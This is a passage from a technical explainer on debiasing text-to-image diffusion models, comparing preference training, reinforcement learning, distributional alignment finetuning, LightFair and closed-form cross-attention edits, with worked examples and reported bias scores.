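All these percentages pool the images from 340 prompts, so they can't show the gaps within individual occupations. A pooled share of 47% women is compatible with an average bias score anywhere from 0.06 to 1.

Results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium suggest that pooling images across occupations can hide gender bias. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) pooled images of 200 occupations from the unmodified model. Two of its three classifiers gave a gender fairness score of 0.99, where 1 is perfect balance. Park and colleagues had found a gender bias score of 0.78 for the same model. Opposite skews in different occupations would produce this pattern, though the two studies also used different prompts and classifiers.

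Runway's training prompts did cross every profession with both genders, which makes balance within occupations plausible. The published figures don't test it.

### Preferences between sets of images

Unlike plain finetuning, which gives the model only examples to imitate, preference training also gives it examples to move away from. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on pairs of images for the same prompt, with one image in each pair preferred to the other. It makes the preferred image more probable than it was in the original model and the other image less probable.

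Direct preference optimization (DPO) works well when one image is clearly better than another, for example because it has sharper hands or matches the prompt more closely. It doesn't work well for balancing gender, because a picture of a male doctor is neither better nor worse than one of a female doctor. If the developer always prefers the woman, the model learns to draw only women. If the developer prefers each equally often, the training updates cancel out.

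Onoda and colleagues give a mathematical version of this argument. Let q(d) be the probability that an image shows group d. The expected number of different groups in k images is

expected coverage = sum over groups of [1 − (1 − q(d))^k]

With one image, the expected number of distinct genders is always 1, however skewed the model is. With two images and two genders, it is 1 + 2q(1 − q), where q is the probability that an image shows a woman. This is 1.18 when q is 10% and peaks at 1.50 when q is 50%. Balance therefore affects this score only when it is computed over at least two images.

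Li, Singh and Grover (2024), in *PopAlign*, built their preferences from whole sets of images. They made the winning set from prompts with group words, such as "Asian male engineer", and the losing set from a neutral prompt. They couldn't get a balanced set by generating many from the neutral prompt and choosing one, because SDXL drew only 6 women among 100 doctors and none among 100 engineers. A face detector and a classifier removed images that didn't match their prompts or were ambiguous, including many astronauts in helmets. They then captioned both sets with the neutral prompt.

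Comparing complete sets at every training step would take too much computation, so Li and colleagues derived a loss that handles one image at a time. Training maximises the average of

log σ(γβ × (log(p/p₀) − μ))

Here p is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a denoising step of the image, and p₀ is the original model's probability for the same step. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The sign γ is +1 for an image from the winning set and −1 for one from the losing set. β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the original, and μ is the average of log(p/p₀) over the batch.

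The signal about balance comes from how often each kind of image appears in the winning and losing sets. Suppose half the doctors in the winning set are women, compared with 6% in the losing set. Pictures of women are about eight times as common among the winners as among the losers, while pictures of men are almost twice as common among the losers. The training updates from individual images add up to a shift toward women, although no single picture of a man counts as bad.

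Li and colleagues trained on 300 neutral prompts and tested on 100 others, with 100 images per prompt. They measured how far the average group probabilities were from equal shares.

| Model | Distance for gender | Distance for race | CLIP match to prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SDXL | 0.417 | 0.666 | 28.2 |
| Plain finetuning on the winning images | 0.307 | 0.471 | 21.3 |
| PopAlign | 0.184 | 0.258 | 28.2 |

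For two groups, multiplying the distance by √2 gives the gap between their shares. The gender split went from about 79/21 to 72/28 with plain finetuning and 63/37 with PopAlign. As written, the formula averages over all images, so opposite skews in different occupations may cancel out, as in Runway's figures.

A toy experiment by Li and colleagues suggests why plain finetuning made images match their prompts less well. They built a model from three bell curves, one each for an over-represented group, an under-represented group, and unrelated content such as trees. The training data contained only the two groups. Plain finetuning and PopAlign both balanced the groups, but plain finetuning lost the unrelated curve, while PopAlign kept it. Such damage isn't inevitable, since CLIP scores barely changed in Runway's test of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

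### Measuring the shares and correcting them

Neither diversity finetuning nor PopAlign adjusts its training to the share of each demographic group in the model's current output, so either can undershoot or overshoot its target. Iterative distribution alignment, the method in *Debiasing Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (He, Xue and colleagues, 2024), does use these shares as feedback. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and, like Fair Diffusion, uses guidance during denoising.

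Each group i has a text vector g(i) and a coefficient a(i). Guidance steers the image away from the sum of a(i) × g(i), so a higher coefficient makes that group less likely. The program starts with every coefficient at 0, generates 100 images, classifies them and updates each coefficient:

new a(i) = old a(i) + α × (share of group i − 1/n)

where n is the number of groups and α sets the size of the correction after the first round. For prompts about a "person", Stable Diffusion drew 74% men. The first update therefore set the coefficient for men to 0.24 and the one for women to −0.24. The next 100 images showed 48% men, and after another update the share was 49%. For six skin types, two updates reduced the KL divergence from 0.238 to 0.003.

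The method also worked on individual occupations, though less completely where the original skew was extreme.

| Occupation | Men before | Men after |
|---|---|---|
| CEO | 100% | 64% |
| Politician | 90% | 65% |
| Professor | 100% | 57% |
| Teacher | 20% | 45% |
| Cashier | 33% | 49% |
| Housekeeper | 2% | 46% |

The average bias score fell from 0.78 to 0.15. The final figures slightly understate the bias, because the program stops when a batch looks balanced enough, which can happen early by chance. Even a perfectly balanced model would average a gap of 0.08 over 100 images. The coefficients apply to only one prompt, and finding them takes 5 to 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics card.

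He and colleagues had first tried reinforcement learning, which tests random variations and favours those that earn a higher reward. It barely reduced the bias. Calculating each reward required a whole batch of images, so every trial of a set of coefficients took more than five minutes.

### Rewarding balance during training

Newer methods use reinforcement learning to change the weights, and they give each image its own reward based on the rest of its batch. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HoloFair*, introduced one called Fair-GRPO. For each neutral prompt, the model generates N images and a classifier counts how many show each group. If N(k) images show group k, the reward for each of them starts as

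ln((N − N(k)) ÷ N(k))

The program subtracts the average of this value over all groups and limits the result to between −5 and 5. In a batch with 12 images of men and 4 of women, each image of a man scores −1.10 and each image of a woman scores +1.10. With eight of each, every image scores 0. Training then makes the denoising steps that produced high-scoring images more probable and penalizes moving far from the original model. Chen and colleagues added together the rewards for gender, age and race and trained only a LoRA.

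Their fairness score, which runs from 0 to 1, combines how evenly the groups appear for plain prompts with a near-worst result for prompts containing words such as "professional" or "poor". Fair-GRPO raised it from 0.66 to 0.79 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 0.52 to 0.68 on version 3.5 Medium. Plain finetuning of 3.5 Medium on a set of labelled face images reached 0.60 by the paper's own formula, although the paper prints 0.62. The gain is about half of Fair-GRPO's, or nearly two-thirds by the printed figure. Chen and colleagues argue that the model didn't exploit the reward, because fairness rose along with it. This is weak evidence, since the same classifiers produced both numbers.

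Onoda and colleagues pointed out that if a method counts the images a classifier assigns to each group, no image earns credit for a group that has none. Their method, MultiMaxPO, uses graded scores instead. For each group, it compares the images in small sets and gives credit to an image that raises the set's best score, so the image closest to a missing group can earn credit. They tested MultiMaxPO with two evaluators that were not used in training.

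Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was finetuned on prompts for "a person" and tested on 200 occupations. Measured with one of the independent classifiers, fairness across five racial groups rose from 0.49 to 0.77, compared with 0.56 when finetuning used a reward based on counts. The share of people labelled white fell from 57% to 27%.

Individual occupations improved much less than the pooled results. The share of occupations whose 16 images included all five groups rose from 9% to 19%. If every occupation had matched the pooled group shares after finetuning, about 65% would have included all five. Much of the pooled improvement therefore came from different occupations overrepresenting different groups.

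The training prompts also mattered. On FLUX.1-dev, the "person" prompts produced 91% women, while the test occupations produced 65% men. Training on the "person" prompts therefore pushed the model toward generating more men, and gender fairness on the occupations stayed at about 0.70. Training on 200 other occupations raised it to 0.80.

Another limit of reinforcement learning is that it can reward only what the model already draws. If 1% of the engineers it draws are women, about 15% of batches of 16 images will contain a woman, and if it never draws one, there is nothing to reward. Finetuning on balanced images avoids this limit because a developer can generate female engineers by naming the group in the prompt and add those images to the training set.

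Developers often use reinforcement learning to improve image quality too, and that can make the images less demographically balanced. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, used common quality scores to adjust the starting noise of images without changing the model's weights. With two of the scores, ImageReward and HPS, a classifier labelled more than 80% of the images of Black people as white after the adjustment. Finetuning on the same scores might have a smaller effect, but a developer who adds a quality reward should measure the demographic shares again.

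Most of this training aims for equal shares. *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models* (Jung, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the developer supply a reference population, such as a balanced face collection or census data. Its training method reduces the largest deviation from that reference across combinations of attributes, so a badly under-represented group still counts even when the average is good. The reference can also depend on the prompt. For "an image of a 2022 FIFA World Cup athlete", a tournament played by men, training would not penalize the model for drawing only men.

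## Finetuning toward a target distribution

A reinforcement-learning reward scores each finished image, but the score doesn't show how the image should change. Shen and colleagues (International Conference on Learning Representations, 2024) get that information from a gender classifier. The classifier is a network, so a program can work backward through it to find which changes to a face would raise the classifier's probability of "female". It can then continue backward through the image generator to find which changes to the weights would produce that face.

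*Deep Reward Supervisions for Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2024) notes that reinforcement learning converges more slowly than backpropagating from the score, but also works with scores that aren't differentiable. The faster method requires a trained classifier for every attribute, according to the comparison of earlier methods in *Debias Anything* (2026), which steers groups with pairs of text prompts.

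### The distributional alignment loss

A loss is a number that training tries to reduce. A classifier can easily supply a loss for one image, such as "make this person look more female", but balance is a property of a set. Shen and colleagues therefore turn the target distribution into a separate target for each image. At each training step, the program works as follows:

1. Generate N images from one neutral prompt with the current model.
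2. Crop the largest face in each image and have the classifier estimate the probability of each group.
3. Draw N group labels at random from the target distribution.
4. Assign one label to each image so that the labels fit the classifier's estimates as closely as possible overall.
5. Average over the possible draws to find how often each image receives each label.
6. Give each image its most frequent label as a target, and ignore images whose label falls below a chosen frequency.

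Step 4 is an optimal transport problem, which means finding the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. If p(i) lists the classifier's probabilities for image i, and u(j) is a label written as a list with a 1 for its group and 0 for the others, the program chooses the assignment σ that minimises

sum over images of |p(i) − u(σ(i))|

where the bars stand for the ordinary straight-line distance. The loss is then

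alignment loss = (1/N) × sum over confident images of −ln(probability of the target group)

Each term is near 0 when the classifier already agrees with the target and grows as the two move apart.

The program could use a fixed set of labels, half female and half male, instead of drawing them at random. Shen and colleagues decided against this because it would require an exact split in every small batch, which even a perfectly fair model rarely produces. It would also treat every assignment as equally certain, although some would flip if the labels changed slightly.

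### Six images worked through

Suppose the target is equal shares of male and female, and the model generates six images of engineers, of which the classifier labels five male and one female. The probabilities in the second column below are invented.

| Image | Probability of "female" | How often it gets a female label | Target | Used at a threshold of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 98% | Female | Yes |
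| 2 | 0.40 | 89% | Female | Yes |
| 3 | 0.20 | 66% | Female | No |
| 4 | 0.10 | 34% | Male | No |
| 5 | 0.05 | 11% | Male | Yes |
| 6 | 0.02 | 2% | Male | Yes |

With two groups, the assignment with the smallest total distance always gives the female labels to the images that look most female. The distance from image 2 to a female label is √2 × (1 − 0.40) = 0.85, compared with 1.39 for image 6. Image 2 therefore gets a female label whenever the draw contains at least two, which is as likely as getting at least two heads in six fair coin tosses (57/64, or 89%). Image 3 needs at least three female labels, which happens only 66% of the time, and image 4 gets a male label equally often, so the program leaves both out.

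Of the four remaining images, three already match their targets and add little to the loss. Image 2 contributes −ln 0.40 = 0.92 of the 1.09 total before the division by six, so the loss mainly trains the model to make that face look female. A fixed three-and-three split would also have trained the model to change image 3.

The confidence threshold excludes a smaller share of images in a larger batch. Shen and colleagues used 24 images and a threshold of 0.8 for gender. By the same calculation, ten images get a female target, ten get a male target, and the threshold excludes the other four.

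The assignment still works if all six engineers are men, because one image will always have the highest probability of "female". A reward based on counts would have no image of a woman to reinforce. Ranking the images also avoids a problem with preference training, which requires one image to be better than another, although a picture of a man is no worse than a picture of a woman. The loss selects the starting noise that can most easily lead to a woman and leaves the rest as men, so one neutral prompt can produce both, and the loss never treats men as worse in general.

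### Keeping the rest of the picture

The alignment loss alone would not penalize a distorted face or an image with no sign of the occupation, as long as the classifier's output matched the target. Two further losses reduce these problems.

The image loss compares each new image with the one that an untouched copy of the model generates from the same prompt and noise. It adds 1 minus the cosine similarity of their CLIP vectors to 1 minus the cosine similarity of their DINO vectors. The face loss compares the new face with the most similar face in a collection of real photographs, using a face-recognition network. Gender training used CelebA for this, which consists of photographs of celebrities, so a "realistic" face there means one that resembles some celebrity. The race runs used FairFace. The complete loss is

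loss = alignment loss + λ(image) × image loss + λ(face) × face loss

A constant weight on the image loss would work against training, because changing a person's apparent gender requires changing the picture. Shen and colleagues therefore vary the weight. For gender, λ(image) is 8 when the original picture already shows the target group. When it shows a different group, the weight falls to 1.6 outside the face and 0.32 on the face. In the six-engineer example, image 1 should stay almost the same, while in image 2 the face can change freely and the background somewhat.

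If the program finds no face, it applies only the image loss. The method therefore relies on faces, and hair outside the crop, clothing and build affect training only through the image loss. Shen and colleagues warn that defining groups by a face classifier may marginalise people with atypical features, and that CLIP and DINO have their own biases.

### Why the exact gradient fails

Reducing the loss requires its gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight affects the loss. This gradient is difficult to calculate for a text-to-image model because the denoising network runs many times, each time starting from the previous run's output. A change in the weights alters the first noise prediction, which alters the image passed to the second step, and so on through the final step.

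Let z(0) be the finished encoding, θ the weights and ε(t) the noise prediction at step t. Steps count down, so step 1 is the last. The chain rule gives

effect of θ on z(0) = −sum over t of A(t) × B(t) × ∂ε(t)/∂θ

The last factor is the direct effect of the weights on one prediction. A(t) is a number fixed by the noise schedule. B(t) carries the effect through all the steps that follow:

B(t) = product over s from 1 to t − 1 of [1 − β(s)/√(1 − ᾱ(s)) × ∂ε(s)/∂z(s)]

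where β(s) is the amount of noise that belongs to step s, and ᾱ(s) is the same quantity as in the noise-mixing formula for training. Each factor measures how far a small disturbance in the unfinished picture grows or shrinks during one step.

A product of many such factors can become very large. If each one enlarged a disturbance by 30%, 19 of them would enlarge it by a factor of about 146. The earliest denoising steps, which have the most steps after them, then dominate the gradient. B(t) also multiplies quantities that differ with every prompt and noise sample, so the gradient varies greatly from one batch to the next.

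Shen and colleagues tested the exact gradient on a simple task. They trained a soft prompt to make the output resemble one fixed picture, as measured by CLIP and DINO. After 1,000 training steps, the loss hadn't fallen. They estimated the gradient at different points in denoising and found that its size and variance exploded toward the noisy end, but not when they removed B(t).

### Cutting the links between steps

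Adjusted direct finetuning, their remedy, replaces B(t) with the identity, which leaves a disturbance unchanged, and sets A(t) to 1:

adjusted effect = −sum over t of ∂ε(t)/∂θ

The program gives the denoising network a copy of the unfinished picture, which the gradient calculation treats as a constant. It then rescales the gradient that passes back through each prediction so that every step counts equally. Neither change affects the forward calculation, so the model generates the same picture.

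The adjusted gradient is approximate because it includes the effect of the weights on every noise prediction but omits how a change in one prediction alters later ones. The first version of the paper, *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023), called the method "biased" direct finetuning for this reason. A biased gradient could in principle point in the wrong direction, so the evidence for using it is experimental. In the fixed-picture test, replacing B(t) was enough to make the loss fall, and setting A(t) to 1 made training steadier.

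Wu and colleagues found the same problem on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and also stopped the gradient at the denoising network's input. Without that change, the gradient's size rose rapidly once they trained 15 or more denoising steps, and a method that trained all 50 failed to improve its score. With the change, another method, which trained half the denoising steps on average, reached a similar score in about half as many training steps as it had needed without it.

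Training only the last few denoising steps would also avoid the explosion, but it can miss features that form early. Wu and colleagues tried to make pictures symmetrical, which depends on the early layout. Their method, which trains five steps spread across denoising, reduced the asymmetry measure to 0.06, while none of the five alternatives got below 0.72. Gender also becomes visible well before the end of denoising, so training only the final steps would probably struggle to change it.

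The difficulty persists in newer models. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching*, trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to score higher on a model of human preferences. The original scored 0.288. A version that kept a single link between steps reached 0.397, and one that cut every link reached 0.394, so cutting them all lowered the score only slightly. These experiments support using a simplified gradient on version 3.5, but they concern image quality and prompt fidelity and don't show that the alignment loss would balance the demographics of its images.

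### The training runs

Shen and colleagues applied the method to Stable Diffusion 1.5. They trained a rank-50 LoRA on the text encoder and left the U-Net unchanged, except where they compared components. Every training prompt followed the template "a photo of the face of a [occupation], a person". They used 1,000 occupations for training, 10 for validation and 50 others for testing.

Training took 10,000 steps for gender, 12,000 for race and 14,000 for both together, with 24 to 32 images per batch. Each run took about 48 hours on eight A100 graphics cards, or 384 card-hours, even with measures to save memory and computation. The program stored the model's numbers at half precision, recalculated intermediate results to save memory, and used a fast sampler that needs about 20 denoising steps. It varied the number of denoising steps between 19 and 23 so that the model wouldn't adapt to one setting.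 *LightFair* reports a quarter of the training burden.

The table gives the bias scores on the 50 test occupations. The last row gives the score that perfectly balanced images would get by chance.

| Trained to balance | Gender | Race | Gender and race combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Gender | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Race | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Gender and race | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
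| Perfect balance | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

A gender score of 0.67 means a split of about 84 to 16, and 0.16 means 58 to 42. Joint training reduced gender bias more than training for gender alone, but the two runs also differed in length, batch size and classifier data, so the reason isn't clear. Balancing race alone made the gender skew slightly worse.

None of the test occupations appeared in training, so the model learned more than corrections for specific occupations. Gender bias fell from 0.84 to 0.11 in images of electrical and electronics repairers, and from 0.95 to 0.10 in images of farm equipment service technicians. For cardiologists it rose from 0 to 0.10, a difference that chance could easily produce. However, training covered 1,000 occupations, so many of the test occupations were probably similar to some of them, and every prompt used the same template.

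### Which part of the model to train

The same loss and gradient can train different parts of the system. Shen and colleagues compared four options for reducing gender bias. One was a soft prompt of five vectors placed before the prompt's own vectors, and the other three used rank-50 LoRAs.

| What they trained | Gender bias score | CLIP-T | CLIP-I | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 0.67 | 0.39 | – | – |
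| Five-vector soft prompt | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Text encoder | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| U-Net | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Text encoder and U-Net | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

The first three options are effectively tied on bias. Scores varied between occupations with a standard deviation of 0.14 to 0.19, so each average is uncertain by at least 0.02, and a second training run might have changed the order. Training both networks, however, probably helped.

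The soft prompt's result is surprising given its size. Its five vectors of 768 numbers contain 3,840 values in total, a twentieth of the number a rank-50 LoRA adds to a single 768 by 768 matrix. The vectors are the same for every occupation and don't specify a demographic group. Hou and colleagues found one such vector inadequate. The alignment loss may explain some of the improvement, since it measures the demographic mix in the finished images, while Hou and colleagues trained on individual noise predictions. But Shen and colleagues also used more vectors and far more training occupations. Their soft prompt changed the images more than the text-encoder LoRA did, with a CLIP-I of 0.70 against 0.77.

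In the table, training only the U-Net gives a bias score as low as training any other single component, and its images stay closest to the originals. Shen and colleagues still advise against it because it damaged the skin texture of some faces and the U-Net learned to exploit the classifier, as described earlier.

The similarity scores may be high partly because the finetuned model exploits the classifier. Lowering the gender score from 0.67 to 0.22 requires changing the apparent gender in roughly a fifth of the images, and a real change should make those images less similar to the originals. If the U-Net learned small alterations that only a classifier responds to, the images could stay nearly the same. The U-Net can make such alterations because it shapes the details of the image directly. The text encoder affects the image only through the vectors that describe the scene, so it is harder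 for it to adjust a patch of skin without changing the person.

The paper doesn't report how often this happened. The lead author looked through the images and marked mismatches, without independent raters. Some of the high similarity could therefore come from fewer needless changes to clothing and background, which would be a real advantage. But the same alterations could also cause errors in the separate test classifiers, so the true bias after U-Net training may be higher than 0.22. Training the text encoder or a soft prompt reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it, because any change that produces the desired classifier output still lowers the loss.

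### Prompts outside the template

People rarely ask for "a photo of the face of" someone, so Shen and colleagues tested their model trained for both gender and race on 40 prompts from web captions. The gender score fell from 0.60 to 0.32, the race score from 0.39 to 0.30 and the combined score from 0.19 to 0.14.

The improvement in race transferred especially poorly. On the training template, joint finetuning had removed 79% of the race score, but on the captions it removed only 23%. For gender, the reduction was 76% on the template and 47% on the captions. Results for single prompts were also uneven:

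| Prompt | Gender before | Gender after | Race before | Race after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A chef in a white coat leans on a table" | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| "A philosopher reading. Oil painting." | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| "English writer and essayist" | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| "portrait of a flamenco dancer" | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.38 |

Part of the remaining gender gap may reflect the wording of the prompts rather than a failure of finetuning. The 40 prompts include "fashionable young model in elegant dress on boat at the lake", which suggests a woman to most readers, but the bias score penalizes any departure from an even split.

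The test prompts for pictures of several people specified "the faces of two" or "three" people in an occupation. Training had used only the largest face in each image, but the other faces changed as well.

| People in the prompt | Faces counted | Gender before | Gender after | Race before | Race after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Largest | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| Two | All | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
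| Three | Largest | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| Three | All | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.19 |

The gender score was lower when it included every face, so people in the background partly offset the skew in the foreground. These scores pool faces from different pictures of the same occupation, so they don't measure whether individual pictures are mixed.

Transfer was weaker still for prompts without an occupation. Given "A beautiful painting of woman" followed by an artist's name, the finetuned model still correctly drew only women. It drew Asian women more often than before, but did not draw Black or Indian women more often. Shen and colleagues conclude that fairer results on general prompts require training on a wider range of prompts. They also checked pictures of celebrities, animals and cartoons for defects and found some loss of smoothness.

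### Training on four kinds of prompt

The researchers mixed four kinds of prompt in one training run to widen the range, then tested the model on unseen prompts of each kind.

| Kind of prompt | Training prompts | Test prompts | Gender before and after | Race before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations in the template | 1,000 | 50 | 0.67, 0.23 | 0.42, 0.10 |
| Sports, such as "a person playing yoga" | 250 | 50 | 0.56, 0.37 | 0.38, 0.11 |
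| Occupations with a style or setting | 150 | 19 | 0.41, 0.31 | 0.37, 0.19 |
| Descriptions of a person | 40 | 10 | 0.37, 0.18 | 0.36, 0.13 |

All eight scores fell, and the match between image and prompt barely changed. On the original template, the gender score was worse after the wider training than after training on occupations alone (0.23 versus 0.16), while the race score was only slightly worse (0.10 versus 0.09).

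Shen and colleagues also noticed more images that combined what they read as male and female features, such as a man with pink lipstick. These images could represent people whom a two-gender classifier ignores, although representing them was not a target. Finetuning could also have favored such images because an ambiguous face avoids a large loss under either label.

Some of the styled prompts were unsuitable for this training because they already indicated a gender. One asked for a bearded writer and used the pronoun "he", and another named Lady Gaga. The paper describes no exception for such prompts, so the loss would have pushed some images of the bearded writer toward a woman. The test set has the same flaw, since its prompts include a "blonde sailor moon" and a barbarian with a "trucker mustache". Equal shares of women and men would be wrong for these prompts, so the gender score of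 0.31 understates how well the model did where balance made sense. A developer who repeats the experiment should first remove every prompt that specifies or clearly implies the attribute being balanced.

### An unequal age target

The program draws its labels from the target distribution, so a developer can set a different target by changing that distribution. Shen and colleagues did this to aim for 75% young people (up to age 39) and 25% old people in every occupation, while also balancing gender and race.

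The assignment works as it did for gender. With five images, a 25% chance of "old" for each label, and this run's confidence threshold of 70%, a draw contains at least one "old" label 76% of the time, so the oldest-looking person gets "old" as a target. A draw contains two or more only 37% of the time, so the second-oldest person gets "young" with 63% confidence, which is below the threshold, and is left out. The other three get "young" with at least 90% confidence.

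| Model | Average share of old people | Standard deviation between occupations | Gender bias score | Race bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.2% | 26.3 points | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Trained on gender and race | 14.7% | 21.6 points | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Trained on gender, race and age | 24.8% | 9.1 points | 0.15 | 0.09 |

The average of 24.8% is almost exactly on target, but the fall in the standard deviation is better evidence, because the original model's results differed widely between occupations in ways its average didn't show. Most occupations ended up near 25%. The remaining variation is more than chance would explain. If every occupation had a true share of 25%, samples of 160 images per occupation would give a standard deviation of about 3.4 points.

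Adding an age target didn't make gender or race less balanced. It also corrected a side effect of finetuning for gender and race alone, which had moved the share of old people further from 25%. The run took 56 hours on the same eight GPUs. Each new set of target shares requires another training run, whereas with attribute sampling a developer can change the target by editing a list of words.

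## Cheaper changes to the weights

Shen and colleagues' training takes a lot of compute because it backpropagates through the image generator at every step. Two kinds of method avoid this. *LightFair* trains only the text encoder, using distances between CLIP vectors. A closed-form edit computes new cross-attention matrices from an equation, without any training.

### Moving the prompt to the middle

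For an occupation such as doctor, *LightFair* generates 50 images from a prompt for a male doctor and 50 from a prompt for a female doctor. It averages the CLIP vectors of each set to get that group's image centre, then adjusts a rank-50 LoRA on the text encoder so that the neutral prompt's vector moves toward a point equally far from both centres. It repeats this for 160 rounds, with new images each time.

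The loss has three terms. Let s(i) be the cosine similarity between the neutral prompt and the image centre of group i, and let K be the number of groups. The first term is the standard deviation of these similarities:

distance loss = √((1/K) × sum over groups of (s(i) − average s)²)

The second term, the quality loss, uses the same formula, but each similarity is between a group's own prompt, such as "female doctor", and that group's image centre. It is nearly the same quantity as Bias-Q, so a lower Bias-Q after training is weak evidence of equal quality. The third term keeps the neutral prompt close to the centre of all the images together:

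regularisation loss = 1 − similarity to the overall centre

The total is the distance loss, plus the quality loss, plus 0.1 times the regularisation loss.

Suppose the neutral prompt has a similarity of 0.26 to the male centre and 0.22 to the female centre. Both are 0.02 from their average, so the distance loss is 0.02. If the two group prompts have similarities of 0.28 and 0.27 to their own images, the quality loss is 0.005. With a similarity of 0.25 to the overall centre, the regularisation loss is 0.75, which is weighted by 0.1, so the total is 0.02 + 0.005 + 0.075 = 0.10. Training can reduce the distance loss to zero by moving both similarities to 0.24. Moving both to 0.05 would also reduce it to zero, but the prompt would no longer describe a doctor, and the regularisation loss would rise to about 0.95.

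### From equal distance to equal frequency

*LightFair* includes a proof that equal distances produce equal numbers of women and men. The proof rests on three assumptions:

1. The chance that an image shows group i depends only on the distance d(i) between the neutral prompt's vector and the encoding of that group, through a bell curve of width ρ.
2. The model always draws what the prompt specifies.
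3. Gender and occupation are statistically independent.

The first assumption gives the formula

chance of group i = exp(−d(i)²/2ρ²) ÷ sum over groups of exp(−d(k)²/2ρ²)

For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2s. In the example above, the squared distances are 1.48 for men and 1.56 for women. If 2ρ² is 0.036, men are about nine times as likely to appear as women (exp(0.08/0.036) ≈ 9.2), so they make up 90% of the images. At equal distances, men and women each have a 50% chance of appearing.

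The third assumption matters little, because if the model always draws a doctor, the chance of "a woman who is a doctor" is the same as the chance of "a woman". The first assumption matters most, and it comes close to assuming the conclusion because it rules out a denoising network that prefers one group. Hou and colleagues made the same objection to Fair Mapping, which also moves prompts to a midpoint. The theory also differs from the model in that CLIP compares images with one vector for the whole prompt, while the denoising network receives a vector for every word.

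The correlation over 80 occupations supports a link between distance and skew, but not the exact formula. After training, the gender bias score in the ablation was still 0.34, a split of 67 to 33. Either training left the distances unequal, or equal distances weren't enough to remove the bias.

The researchers also checked for faces that mix the two groups, a problem FairImagen had without its added noise. The classifier gave the doctor a 45% to 55% probability of being male in 5 out of 100 images after training and 6 out of 100 before, so the method doesn't seem to reach balance by drawing ambiguous people.

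### Why the original encoder goes first

During generation, *LightFair* uses the original text encoder to guide the first quarter of denoising and the finetuned one to guide the rest, because it treats occupation as coarse information and gender as fine information. Fine details emerge later because the power in a photograph falls roughly with the square of the spatial frequency, while the added noise is equally strong at every frequency. A detail ten times finer has about a hundredth of the power against the same noise.

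That division is debatable, since hair length and build are fairly coarse. Trials with different switching points give stronger support for switching a quarter of the way through. Using the finetuned encoder from the start sometimes put stray objects in the picture, and switching late left the bias close to its original level. FairQueue's soft prompts start at almost the same point, a fifth of the way through.

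### What the loss terms contribute

The ablation removed parts of the method and measured gender bias on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Version | Bias score | Bias-Q | CLIP-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.70 | 1.15 | 30.34 |
| Three versions with only part of the loss | 0.67, 0.56, 0.49 | 1.07, 0.93, 1.12 | 30.45, 30.51, 28.38 |
| All three loss terms | 0.45 | 0.88 | 30.29 |
| All three, plus foreground extraction | 0.34 | 0.81 | 32.19 |

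The distance loss lowered the bias score and the quality loss lowered Bias-Q, but the gains were limited. The researchers attributed this to overfitting, which the regularisation loss reduced. Together, the three losses lowered the bias score by 0.25.

Foreground extraction lowered the bias score by another 0.11. It uses the group prompt to emphasise the person in each training image, so desks and doors have less influence on the image centres. The last two bias scores each have a reported spread of about 0.10, so the size of this reduction is uncertain.

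The method transferred poorly to a Stable Diffusion model whose denoising network is a transformer, where the bias score fell only from 0.33 to 0.29.

### How much training it saves

The paper's main claim is that its method cuts the training burden to a quarter. The detailed figures show a larger reduction compared with Shen and colleagues' method, which has 18.3 million trainable parameters instead of 3.7 million and takes 14.4 seconds per training iteration instead of 2.4.

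The timing probably doesn't include generating the images needed for the centres. *LightFair* reports 0.063 seconds per denoising step, so one image made in 50 steps would take about 3.2 seconds, longer than the whole iteration. Time per iteration also doesn't reflect the scope of the training. *LightFair*'s main experiments use six occupations (doctor, CEO, taxi driver, nurse, artist and teacher), compared with Shen and colleagues' 1,000, and its tests with freely worded prompts use the same six.

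### Editing what "doctor" means to the denoising network

Closed-form edits act one stage later, in the cross-attention layers. Each layer multiplies a word's vector by two matrices. One produces a key, which determines which parts of the picture the word affects, and the other produces a value, which determines what the word adds there. The key and value don't depend on the picture or the denoising step, so a developer can calculate the change to the matrices from text alone.

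*Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov, 2023) introduced this approach, called TIME, for image generators. The developer supplies a source prompt, such as "a CEO", and a destination prompt, such as "a female CEO". The text encoder uses context to compute each word's vector, so the vector for "CEO" in the destination prompt carries some of the meaning of "female". TIME changes the matrices so that "CEO" in the source prompt produces nearly the same keys and values as "CEO" in the destination prompt.

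Let W be one of the original matrices, c(i) a word vector from the source prompt, and v(i) the output that W gives for the matching word in the destination prompt. The new matrix W′ minimises

sum over words of ‖W′c(i) − v(i)‖² + λ‖W′ − W‖²

The first part pulls the outputs toward their targets, and the second penalises any change to the matrix. Setting the derivative to zero gives the solution:

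W′ = (λW + sum of v(i)c(i)ᵀ) (λI + sum of c(i)c(i)ᵀ)⁻¹

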